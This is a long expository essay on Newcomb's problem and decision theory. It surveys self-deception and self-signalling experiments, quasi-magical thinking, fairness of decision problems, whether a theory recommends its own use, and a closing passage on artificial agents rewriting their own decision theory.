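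Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls the study elegant but sees no need for the hidden belief. A student's behaviour makes sense if she wanted a healthy heart and believed staying in the water longer would be a sign of one. She needn't also have believed, at any level, that she was trying to produce the sign. Mele compares her to Ann, who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she were a successful lawyer. Ann believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She is wrong about her motives, but she doesn't secretly know the truth. Mele also borrows a suggestion from Quattrone and Tversky about how the deniers came to believe their denials. Most people think they can't control their pain threshold, so a student could easily conclude that she had simply reached hers.

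Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that a motive alone is not enough to explain this. They argue that whatever shifted a student's tolerance had to detect when she would naturally have pulled her arm out, and then make her do it earlier or later. This produced new evidence, whereas ordinary wishful thinking only interprets existing evidence favorably. That difference is real, but it doesn't establish the hidden belief. The body can detect and respond to something without the person having any belief about it, as when it adjusts her breathing to the level of carbon dioxide in her blood.

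If Mele is right, people can act for the sake of good news while sincerely believing that they are doing nothing of the kind.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) later found the same pattern in women for whom pain tolerance supposedly indicated how good their skin would be in future. The women shifted their tolerance in the flattering direction, but their judgments of their own effort shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers call this "effort denial", and they found it again when people searched for a hidden picture in a task that supposedly measured self-control. The first experiment is close to the cold-water test, but neither repeats it exactly.

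Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) studied what makes this possible in *Self-deception requires vagueness*. In four experiments, people were told that speed at tracking a dot was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence, and then tracked a dot as quickly as they could. Some got precise feedback on their performance and others got only vague feedback. Self-deception appeared only when the feedback was vague. In the researchers' explanation, vagueness lets a person choose whether to regard what she did as something she brought about on purpose (an intervention) or something she merely noticed about herself (an observation). Only an observation is good evidence about her intelligence.

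Newcomb's problem leaves very little room for that kind of self-deception. The students in the cold-water test could convince themselves that they hadn't acted on purpose, because it was uncertain how long they could bear the cold. A one-boxer either picks up the thousand or leaves it, and she knows which she has done. She might be wrong about *why* she left the money, but she can't easily convince herself that she didn't mean to leave it.

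### Signalling to oneself

Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, offer a theory of why anyone would bother to produce good news about a thing they can't change. On their account, people get two rewards from an act. One comes from what the act brings about. The other is the pleasure or pain of what the act reveals about the person who did it:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × (value of self-image after the act − value of self-image before it)

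The weight λ measures how much a person cares about what their choice reveals about them. Eating one salad won't make a dieter slim, but by ordering it she learns that she is the kind of person who can resist the alternative. Someone who takes even a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief, just as he would if he took the whole plate.

Self-signalling resembles evidential decision theory, but its reward is an ordinary effect of the act. The student who keeps her arm in the cold water feels reassured that evening because of what she did. A causal decision theorist who expected to fool herself in this way could therefore approve of it, if the comfort outweighed the pain. The matching reward in Newcomb's problem is the pleasure of expecting a million dollars until the box is opened. Few people would give up $1,000 for that, so self-signalling explains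 the cold-water result better than it explains one-boxing.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the theory on 85 students at Princeton who were unfamiliar with Korean writing. The students classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like", earning two cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the same characters in a different order, this time guessing whether each one would be male or female before it appeared, and classifying it once they had seen it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents.

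Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she called female the first time. She can admit that her guess was wrong, or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing her mind about the character won't make the guess right, since the earlier group has already settled the answer, and it may well cost her two cents.

To vary the temptation, the experimenters offered $40 bonuses to the top three performers. One group of students competed on the accuracy of their classifications and the other on the accuracy of their guesses.

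| Share of trials in which a student... | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed her earlier classification, so that her guess looked right | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Reversed her earlier classification, so that her guess looked wrong | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

The second row shows how often people changed their minds when doing so didn't help their guesses, so the difference between the rows measures self-deception. That difference was more than twice as large when the $40 depended on guessing well, and the students gave up accuracy to feel that they were winning.

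Confidence was highest among students who deceived themselves a moderate amount. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think the heaviest self-deceivers got less comfort from it because they were partly aware of what they were doing. Their model allows for this. Imagine a student who has guessed "male" and is certain, deep down, that the character is female. If she says "female", she has to admit that the guess failed. If she is the sort of person who says "male" whatever she sees, then saying it tells her nothing, and her confidence in the guess stays at 50%. Let *a* be the value to her of a correct guess and *c* the value of a correct classification. Saying "male" loses her *c* and preserves hope worth λ × 0.5*a*, so she says it if

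λ > 2*c*/*a*

She gets no reassurance from saying "male" and doesn't believe it. She says it because "female" would be so convincing.

The paper opens with a real incident of this sort. A doctoral student who had little to show for six years of work announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said she would never finish it, and she threw her drink in his face. She may have convinced herself that she would finish, or she may have known that she was unlikely to and couldn't bear to hear it. She would have made the same announcement in either case.

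### Voters, prisoners and a Newcomb game

The second experiment in Quattrone and Tversky's paper was about voting and involved 315 students. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined supporting one of two parties in a country where each party had four million supporters and there were four million independents. Some read that the independents would decide the election because supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates. Others read that the independents were evenly split, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

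A student in the second group, unlike one in the first, could treat her own decision to vote as a sign that people like her would vote too, and so that her party would win. As Quattrone and Tversky predicted, more students in the second group said they would vote. Prelec and Bodner call this "magical" self-signalling, because people can feel as though their own vote makes the others turn out.

Wikisum objects that people may not do in real life what they say they would in a questionnaire. The students may also have had a simpler reason. Many people will feel that they ought to do their share if supporters' turnout is going to decide an election, even if they have no view about what their vote indicates.

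In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had volunteers play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, facing each opponent only once. Sometimes the experimenters told the volunteers what the opponent had done. Volunteers cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

This is odd, because the opponent must have either cooperated or defected. A player who would defect in both cases seems to have no reason to cooperate just because she doesn't know which case she is in. Kindness doesn't explain it either, since a kind player would be at least as generous to someone she knew had cooperated.

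Shafir and Tversky also gave volunteers a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a computer program had supposedly used their earlier choices to predict this one. 65% took only the one box. (The stakes were far below a million dollars.)

Shafir and Tversky proposed that these people acted as if they could influence the program or their opponents, without really believing that they could. They called this way of acting "quasi-magical thinking". If they are right, many ordinary one-boxers are only acting as if their choice mattered, though they never decided to pretend.

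Other psychologists explain the prisoner's dilemma result without any magical thinking. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, a study from January 2026, reviews several proposals. One is that people are reluctant to think through both possibilities when they don't know the other player's move, so they sometimes don't notice that defecting is better. Similarly, the dominance argument may not have occurred to a newcomer who takes one box. Another proposal is that uncertainty makes players pay less attention to the differences between their own payoffs and more to the differences between their opponents'.

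The effect doesn't always appear, either. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists results from seven other prisoner's dilemma games. In four of them, players cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's move. In the clearest case, they cooperated 37% of the time when they didn't know, 23% when they knew the other player had cooperated and 20% when they knew the other player had defected. In the remaining three games, players cooperated at least as often in one or both of the conditions where they knew the move.

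There is much less evidence on the Newcomb game. A search of PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, finds no later experiment that repeats it, but PubMed doesn't cover much of the work in psychology and economics. Until more results appear, the 65% is best treated as a finding about one group of volunteers.

### Why the choices don't reveal the belief

Even a large, reliable majority for one-boxing wouldn't show what one-boxers believe. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, make this difficulty precise with a mathematical model of cooperation. In the model, a player believes that with probability α her opponent will make the same choice as she does, whatever she chooses, and that with probability 1 − α her opponent will choose independently. A player with α = 0 is the standard rational agent of game theory.

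Take a game that pays each player $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. If the opponent is going to match her choice, the player gains $2 by cooperating. If the opponent chooses independently, she loses $1 by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. So she cooperates if

α × $2 > (1 − α) × $1

which is true whenever α is above one third.

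Suppose three people all choose as if α were one half. Maria thinks that cooperating will somehow make her opponent cooperate too. Nadia thinks her choice has no influence, but that people tend to choose alike, so her cooperation is a sign that her opponent will also cooperate. Olga believes neither and cooperates because defecting feels like asking for trouble. All three cooperate, and they would make the same choices as one another in every other game the model covers. Daley and Sadowski point out that evidential reasoning like Nadia's is "observationally equivalent" to magical thinking in their games. They assume that magical thinking is a mistake rather than inferring it from people's choices.

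Revealing the opponent's move doesn't help to tell Maria and Nadia apart. Maria doesn't think she can influence a move that somebody has already made, so she defects. Nadia now knows what her opponent did, so her own choice no longer gives her evidence about it, and she defects too. We would therefore expect either of them to show the drop in cooperation that Shafir and Tversky found.

Timing looks more promising. Daley and Sadowski mention an experiment in which people bet more on a coin that someone was about to toss than on a coin that had already landed out of sight. The evidence about the coin is the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that people felt they had some influence over the toss. Someone who one-boxed only because of a feeling like that should lose interest in one-boxing on hearing that the predictor has already filled the box, but Nadia wouldn't.

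### Asking people what they think is going on

In *Isn't everyone like me?*, Rubinstein and Salant recorded people's choices and also asked what they expected others to choose. They propose that people who choose an action tend to expect it from others more than people who choose differently do. They tested this with a game in which players who care only about their own payoff should show the opposite pattern, because such players do better by choosing an action they expect the other player not to choose. Nadia needs to believe that others are like her. But people who report this belief may not have chosen because of it, since they might have chosen first and then assumed that everyone else would do the same.

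Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010), in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, came closer to the philosophers' question. They gave more than 100 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology six financial scenarios. In one, the student works for a bank and must buy either dollars or euros, while a competitor faces the same choice.

| | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
| --- | --- | --- |
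| You buy dollars | $1 billion | $50 million |
| You buy euros | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

Buying euros dominates. But the students also learned that the competitor's choice had matched theirs 90% of the time in the past. By the evidential calculation, dollars are worth 0.9 × $1 billion + 0.1 × $50 million = $905 million, and euros are worth 0.9 × $100 million + 0.1 × $1.2 billion = $210 million. This is Newcomb's problem with a competitor in place of the predictor.

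The researchers varied the explanation for the match. In some scenarios the competitor responded to the student's choice, in others both had independently consulted the same economic data, and in the rest the students got no explanation. The students chose the dominant option 51% of the time when the competitor was responding to them, 64% when both used the same data, and 66% without an explanation. Whether the competitor supposedly chose at the same time as the student or afterwards made no significant difference. This is some evidence against explaining the students' choices by a simple feeling of control over the future.

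The students also wrote down their reasons. Where they had received no explanation, those who assumed that their choice would influence the competitor cooperated 88% of the time in one scenario and 96% in the other. Those who assumed that some outside factor lay behind both choices cooperated only 6% and 18% of the time. So most of the cooperators in these scenarios seem to have believed, like Maria, that they had some influence, rather than accepting that they had none and cooperating anyway.

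Among students who were told that both sides had used the same data, and whose written reasons showed that they understood this, about a third still passed up the dominant option. Of all the participants in these experiments, they most resemble the evidential one-boxer, but they could equally have been acting as if they had an influence they knew they lacked.

No money was at stake, and the students explained their choices only after making them. A student who had cooperated on a hunch might well have looked for a justification afterward and said that her choice could influence the outcome. The students' reasons are better evidence than their choices alone, but they don't prove what the students were thinking when they chose.

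### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Olga cooperates without believing in any influence or any omen. The psychologist Jane Risen thinks this state of mind is ordinary. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where she works, Risen starts from the idea that people make fast, intuitive judgments and sometimes correct them by slower reasoning. The usual version implies that people who notice a mistake will correct it, but Risen treats noticing and correcting as separate steps. A sports fan may know that his clothes can't affect the game, but still wear his lucky socks and feel more hopeful because of them.

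Risen calls this "acquiescence" in her paper *Believing What We Don't Believe* (2016). In work with Thomas Gilovich, she describes people who avoid tempting fate even though they would deny that fate exists, and who may roll their eyes at themselves while doing it. Chicago Booth also reports experiments she ran with Benjamin Converse and Travis Carter, in the laboratory and at a job fair. People were more likely to give to charity when they badly wanted something they couldn't control, as though the universe might reward them for it.

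Acquiescence is easiest when it costs little. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have eaten peanuts at launches since 1964, when a mission succeeded after six failures, though a spokesperson insists that nobody there believes in the peanuts. Peanuts cost almost nothing, while one-boxing means giving up $1,000. But $1,000 may seem small next to a million, and a person who fully understands the dominance argument may still feel that taking both boxes is pushing her luck.

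If she then takes only the opaque box, she is acquiescing to an intuition she has already rejected, because she doesn't make the effort to resist it. This differs from acceptance, which takes effort. She could sincerely report that she thinks two-boxing is rational, that her choice can't affect what is in the box, and that she would feel sick reaching for the thousand.

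## When success depends on sincerity and when only on the act

Someone who thinks two-boxing is rational, but can't bring herself to take the extra thousand dollars, will probably still find a million dollars in box B. The predictor rewards her for the act, whatever she thinks of it. Other puzzles reward something else, and in some of them she would get nothing.

### What earns the money

| What the payoff responds to | Example | Who gets paid |
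| --- | --- | --- |
| The act the predictor expects | Newcomb's problem | Anyone who will reliably leave the $1,000 |
| A sincere intention or promise | The toxin puzzle, and Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver judges honesty | Anyone who means it at the time |
| The theory the chooser follows | A mind reader who pays only followers of EDT | Followers of EDT, whatever they go on to do |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care "how or why you one-box", as long as you do it predictably. Cooper and colleagues build the same idea into their formal definition of such problems, in which everybody else's behaviour depends only on the agent's policy, meaning how likely she is to choose each act. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish an exact copy of the agent from anyone else who acts as she does in every relevant situation, including someone who only pretends to share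 her beliefs.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests treating such comparisons as experiments in which we change one thing and work out how the payoff changes. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to change. If we change the act and keep the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we change the theory a person uses and let the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more.

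Suppose 1,000 people will all take only the opaque box, though half think this is rational and half think it is a mistake. If the predictor is right about 99% of each half, both halves average $990,000.

This applies to people who pretend to *believe* in one-boxing and then one-box. Someone who only pretends that she *will* one-box is a two-boxer, and she gets the million only if she fools the predictor. If the predictor is good, the easiest way to look like a one-boxer is to be one. A commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that what helps in Newcomb's problem is for others to think you irrational, much as people sometimes profit from pretending to be foolish. Schwarz agrees, but says that it would also help to have really been irrational all along.

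In the toxin puzzle, the chooser wins the prize by really intending to drink the toxin, whether or not they then drink it. They also need to believe that drinking is rational, but only if Kavka was right that a clear-headed person can't form the intention without that belief.

Whether the hitchhiker needs to be sincere depends on the driver. If he reads faces for honesty, he will rescue a woman who means to pay but will change her mind in town. He will leave behind a woman who is lying but would pay out of embarrassment once she got to the cash machine. A driver who predicts what people will do makes the opposite choice in both cases, and belongs in the first row of the table.

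Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts will follow EDT. A habit of leaving money behind would not earn the money. But "follow" could mean two things, because someone might make every choice by EDT's method while thinking that CDT is the correct standard. A mind reader who examines methods would still pay that person, so a sincere belief that EDT is correct is required only if she examines convictions.

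### The pretender who might lapse

Pretenders may not be perfectly reliable. Suppose a woman thinks two-boxing is rational and plans to leave the thousand anyway, but there is a probability *q* that she will give in at the last moment and take both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what she actually does, lapses included. Her expected payoff is

(1 − *q*) × $990,000 + *q* × $11,000 = $990,000 − *q* × $979,000

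If she never lapses, she expects $990,000, the same as a steadfast believer. If her probability of lapsing, *q*, is 0.1, she expects $892,100, with $892,000 from box B and $100 from the occasions when she takes the thousand. Each percentage point added to *q* lowers her expected winnings by $9,790.

Against this predictor, sincerely believing in one-boxing is worth only as much as the reliability it adds. If the belief would cut her chance of lapsing from 10% to 1%, it would be worth $88,110 to her. It might well have that effect, since she would no longer be acting against her own judgement. But a believer can also lapse if somebody explains the dominance argument to her just before she chooses, and someone who dreads tempting fate may one-box more reliably than either a believer or a person who only acts like one.

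Other predictors would treat the same woman very differently. In his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the being leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will consciously randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. This rule doesn't strictly cover a woman who fears that her nerve will fail, but a predictor could easily extend it to anyone with a foreseeable chance of two-boxing. Another predictor might fill the box for everyone who is more likely than not to one-box. In the last two rows below, the predictor knows *q* exactly but can't foresee how the woman will act on the day.

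| Predictor | Payoff if she never lapses | Payoff if she lapses 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresees the act itself, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $892,100 |
| Fills the box if one-boxing is more likely than not | $1,000,000 | $1,000,100 |
| Leaves the box empty if there is any chance of a lapse | $1,000,000 | $100 |

A one-in-ten chance of lapsing costs her practically everything with the strictest predictor, but with the most lenient it earns her $100 more than a sincere one-boxer gets.

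*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a general rule for agents who take both boxes with some fixed probability. The rule compares the rate at which the chance of an empty box rises with that probability to the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here 0.001. If the rate is always higher than the ratio, it is best never to two-box, and if it is always lower, it is best always to two-box. With the 99% accurate predictor, the chance of an empty box rises by 0.98 percentage points for each percentage point added to the probability of two-boxing. That rate is nearly a thousand times the ratio, so it is best never to two-box.

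In intermediate cases, a small chance of lapsing can be best. Suppose the chance of an empty box is the square of the chance of lapsing. The best policy is then to lapse one time in 2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than never lapsing.

### Which problems are fair

Two-boxers often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor can do this, for example by paying people for choosing alphabetically, but they deny that Newcomb's predictor does.

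Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this definition, the problem with the mind reader who pays followers of EDT is unfair, and so is one where he pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair, though Nozick's original version arguably doesn't, because if two people both leave the thousand but one of them decided by tossing a coin, his predictor treats them differently.

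In a fair problem, a belief can affect the payoff only by affecting what the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears to outperform its rivals across fair problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where it loses. If they are right, a person who thinks FDT is false but reliably imitates its followers will do equally well.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody has a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes people for acting like *Carl*. But they don't know how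 to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls it "a pretty weak argument" to say that FDT does best in a class of problems that nobody can define or show to be important. Which theory does best depends on the world people live in, and in a world where followers of FDT were burned at the stake, it would be better to follow any other theory. He also thinks the argument begs the question, because causal decision theorists say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem and so won't agree that FDT does better there.

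Schwarz traces the difficulty to the word "depends". If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what *would* happen, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz accepts that on some reading FDT's followers get more in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. He prefers to compare how people do across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. For example, anyone who can already see a million dollars gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. He concedes that he can't prove his test is the right one.

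These objections weaken the claim that FDT is the best theory more than they weaken the contrast between Newcomb's predictor and a predictor who rewards choosing alphabetically. A causal decision theorist can accept that contrast too.

### A counterexample for any theory

The game with Fiona's copy has a more general form. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no theory can guarantee its followers at least as much as everyone else in every fair problem. Take any decision theory X. The chooser may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if X permits taking it and otherwise put $2,000 inside, and the chooser knows this.

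| What X permits | Opaque box holds | Followers of X get | Someone else could get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, a rival theory that recommends the opposite box does better. In the third, a follower of X who happens to take the transparent box gets as much as anyone, but X permits her to take the empty one instead. Adding a rule to X for this case doesn't help, because the result is a new theory with a counterexample of its own. (Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which rules out Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement in its simple form.)

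Fiona would take the transparent box in the version built for FDT, reasoning that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended it. She would leave with $1,000, knowing that the other box held $2,000. Someone who claimed to follow FDT but took the opaque box would collect the $2,000. A causal decision theorist facing the version built for CDT would have the same trouble as Carl in Damascus. The opaque box is worth more if CDT permits only the transparent one, but it is empty if CDT permits taking it.

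Skalse points out that it is hard to find a principle that excludes this problem as unfair. People can win it, and someone can set it up without knowing which theory the chooser follows. It doesn't require a predictor, only someone who can work out what X permits. Joyce's defence of Rachel, that Irene was rich because she had better options, doesn't work here either, because everyone faces the same boxes with the same contents.

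Another reply is that X's recommendation is right even though others do better. If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, whereas they would get nothing if it permitted only the opaque one. But the people who take the $2,000 don't seem to be making a mistake either. If neither group is mistaken, what is rational for a person depends on which theory she follows. Skalse doubts that this differs from saying that followers of different theories face different problems.

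Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's situations can match: they can have the same boxes and payoffs, the same observations, or the same credences. Followers of X and of a rival theory see the same boxes with the same contents. But if they know which theories they follow, they differ in what they expect to find given each choice. If a fair comparison requires the same credences, the counterexample fails, because the two people aren't facing the same problem.

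This reply also creates a problem for one-boxers. Suppose an evidential and a causal decision theorist face Newcomb's predictor, and each knows which theory she follows. The evidential theorist can infer that box B is probably full, and the causal theorist that it is probably empty, so their credences differ too. A one-boxer who used this reply to defend her theory could no longer ask a two-boxer who knew which theory she followed why she wasn't rich.

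## Must a correct decision theory recommend its own use?

People who follow different decision theories may not face comparable problems even when they are offered the same boxes, so it is hard to say what their winnings show about the theories. Another test avoids this comparison by applying a decision theory to the question of which theory to follow, and checking whether that theory is among the best by its own standard.

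CDT can fail this test, because a causal decision theorist who expects to face the predictor next week would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer. The money alone gives her only a practical reason to change her mind. But if a correct theory has to recommend its own use, CDT's failure is evidence that CDT is false. She could then stop believing it because of that evidence, without having to trick herself.

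### Applying a theory to itself

The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision. In a passage that Meacham quotes, he calls a series of decision problems a "world" and calls the question of which theory to use throughout it the "world decision problem". Someone can answer that question using the theory she is assessing. The theory will recommend itself for some worlds but may recommend a rival for others.

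Meacham makes this precise using what he calls a comprehensive strategy, which specifies an act for every decision problem an agent could face, given her credences, her values and the acts open to her. A decision theory's verdicts determine which strategies its followers act on. The theory can also rank all possible strategies by how good it would be to act on them, given an agent's present credences and values. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending, from that agent's point of view, if the strategies its followers act on are among those it ranks highest.

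No sensible theory will pass from every point of view, and Meacham sets aside three kinds of agent for whom failure would be harmless:

- Someone who expects her beliefs to get worse. She knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She would do best to follow a rule that always bets on heads, but the fault lies with her memory.
- Someone who expects her values to change. She now cares about the happiness of sentient beings and thinks she will later care only about money. She would prefer a rule that kept her promoting happiness.
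- Someone who thinks she may not stick to the theory. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at the local bar, so the best strategy for her would be to go there and not drink. EDT tells her to stay at home, because she expects that she would drink.

Meacham finds that neither EDT nor CDT always recommends its own use, even to agents who expect to respond to evidence in the standard way, keep the same values and follow the theory reliably.

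A theory can recommend its own use and still leave its followers with less money than one-boxers. Suppose the predictor made her prediction before the chooser was born. No strategy the chooser adopts can affect the prediction, so CDT ranks two-boxing strategies highest and recommends itself. But its followers expect $11,000, while one-boxers expect $990,000.

### Where the two standard theories fail

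EDT does not recommend its own use when both boxes are transparent. Its followers take both boxes once they see the contents, and the predictor foresees this. Before she looks, an evidential decision theorist can work out that she would do far better by following a rule of taking one box whatever she sees, so EDT ranks that rule above itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see into box B, she will one-box, and a predictor who knows about the blindfold will probably fill the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to look. They find this alarming because a rational person can always ignore information that doesn't help her, so she shouldn't expect it to harm her.

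For CDT, Meacham uses a case called Satan's Apple, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In a minute he will offer Eve the largest piece, then the next one 30 seconds later, the next 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all by the end of the second minute. Each piece is worth as much to Eve as its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, which has a value of -10 for her. She knows all this, and she thinks her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others.

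When Satan offers the first piece, Eve reasons by dominance. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces, refusing this one won't prevent her expulsion. If she is going to accept only finitely many of them, taking this one won't get her expelled. Either way, she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, which is worth 1/4, and to every piece after that, so she takes them all.

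| What Eve does | Value to her |
| --- | --- |
| Refuses every piece | 0 |
| Takes the first 100 pieces and then stops | Just under 1 |
| Takes every piece | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Eve can predict this before Satan makes his first offer. In terms of causal effects, a rule that takes 100 pieces and stops is worth nearly 10 more to her than CDT, so CDT ranks that rule above itself. (An evidential decision theorist ends up outside the garden too, if she thinks that none of her choices is evidence about the others.)

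By CDT's standard, there is no piece Eve should have refused. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, states the principle behind the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one about sequences of choices. Eve breaks the principle about sequences by obeying the one about single acts every time she chooses.

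Schwarz gives a reason to be careful about moving from plans to acts. When a predictor is involved, being able to choose a whole plan can change what is on offer. Someone who controls two choices at once can make better use of whatever is in the boxes, but she may also be more likely to find less in them. People tend to assume there is no such effect when they feel that a plan worth choosing must also be worth carrying out. This is a fair warning about predictors, but it doesn't help Eve, because Satan offers her the same pieces whether or not she can choose a whole plan.

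The same trouble can arise without an infinite number of pieces. Meacham also describes a finite case, suggested by the philosopher Reed Richter in 1986. The man who has an appointment with Death is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and if he isn't in a city by then, jackals will eat him, which would be a worse way to die. He chooses his direction one step at a time. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. If he follows CDT, he will wander about for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time left to reach the nearer city. He can foresee this too. He would have done better to pick either city and keep walking.

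### Whether the inability to bind oneself is an excuse

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's situation, not decision theory, for what happens to her. They say that rational people who can't irrevocably commit themselves to a course of action are exploited in certain situations. Meacham generalises their defence as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

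Binding here means having the extra option, at any point, of choosing a whole course of action and going straight to its outcome. Meacham distinguishes this from having a strong will, which wouldn't help Eve. She could firmly resolve to take 100 pieces, but CDT would still recommend taking the 101st when Satan offered it, so she could keep her resolution only by departing from CDT.

If agents can bind themselves in advance, both theories pass the test. Before she looks, the evidential decision theorist binds herself to take one box. Eve binds herself to take a finite number of pieces, and the man in the desert binds himself to go to a particular city. If the Binding Principle is true, neither theory has failed in a way that matters.

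Meacham thinks it is false, because giving an agent an extra option gives her a different problem. He compares it with an earlier defence of CDT, that the man in Damascus would stop changing his mind if he could choose a city at random. A man with a coin whose toss Death can't predict has a 50% chance of surviving, while a man without one has almost none. If CDT gives bad advice to the man without a coin, we can't defend it by saying that it would give good advice to the other. Meacham adds that knowing everything would also be useful, but that this doesn't allow us to ignore a theory's bad results for people who don't.

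He does accept a weaker excuse. If *no* theory could keep an agent out of trouble unless she could bind herself, it would be unfair to hold the trouble against any particular theory. But some theories can. Meacham constructs one, called cohesive decision theory, that tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the outset. She gives each comprehensive strategy the value

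Σ (initial credence in world *w*, supposing she follows the strategy) × (initial value of *w*)

where Σ means adding up over all the worlds she thinks possible. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. The "supposing" can be evidential or causal, so the theory has two versions. Under either, Eve may stop after 100 pieces, and she needs no willpower, earlier plan or power to bind herself.

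Several people have complained to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences instead of her initial ones. He replies that the strategy already tells her what to do in the light of her current credences, so she isn't ignoring what she has learned. If the complaint is that only standard decision theory uses current credences in a reasonable way, it assumes the theory that it is supposed to defend. (Her "initial" credences needn't be the ones she had as a baby. Meacham prefers to use the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all.)

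Meacham concludes that a theory's failure to recommend itself counts against it and gives people some reason to look for a better one. He doesn't say that the theory must be false.

### What a causal decision theorist would turn herself into

A person who discovers that her decision theory recommends a different one may find it hard to switch, but a computer program might rewrite itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper on the design of advanced artificial agents, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what a program that started with CDT would become. If such an agent could be relied on to fix its own decision theory, its designers wouldn't have to find the right one first.

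In one example, a program will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The program can rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 somebody copies it, at time 3 each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

At time 1, CDT recommends a rewrite that will make the program cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate and earns 2 instead of 1. If the program misses that chance, CDT recommends no change at time 3, because changing one copy no longer affects the other. The program has the same goals at both times, but it can causally affect less at time 3.

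More generally, Soares and Fallenstein argue that at any given time, CDT recommends that an agent rewrite itself to always do what causal reasoning at that time would have picked. The rewritten agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite, but badly in those that began before it.

Suppose a causal decision theorist can rewrite herself on Monday and will play Newcomb's game later in the week, once against each of two predictors who are 99% accurate. One scanned her on Sunday, and the other will scan her on Tuesday. She rewrites herself to take one box in the game with Tuesday's predictor, because the rewrite will cause that predictor to expect her to. Nothing she does on Monday can affect Sunday's scan, so she leaves herself disposed to take both boxes in the game with Sunday's predictor.

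| Agent | Game with Sunday's predictor | Game with Tuesday's predictor | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows CDT and never rewrites herself | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Follows CDT until Monday's rewrite | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
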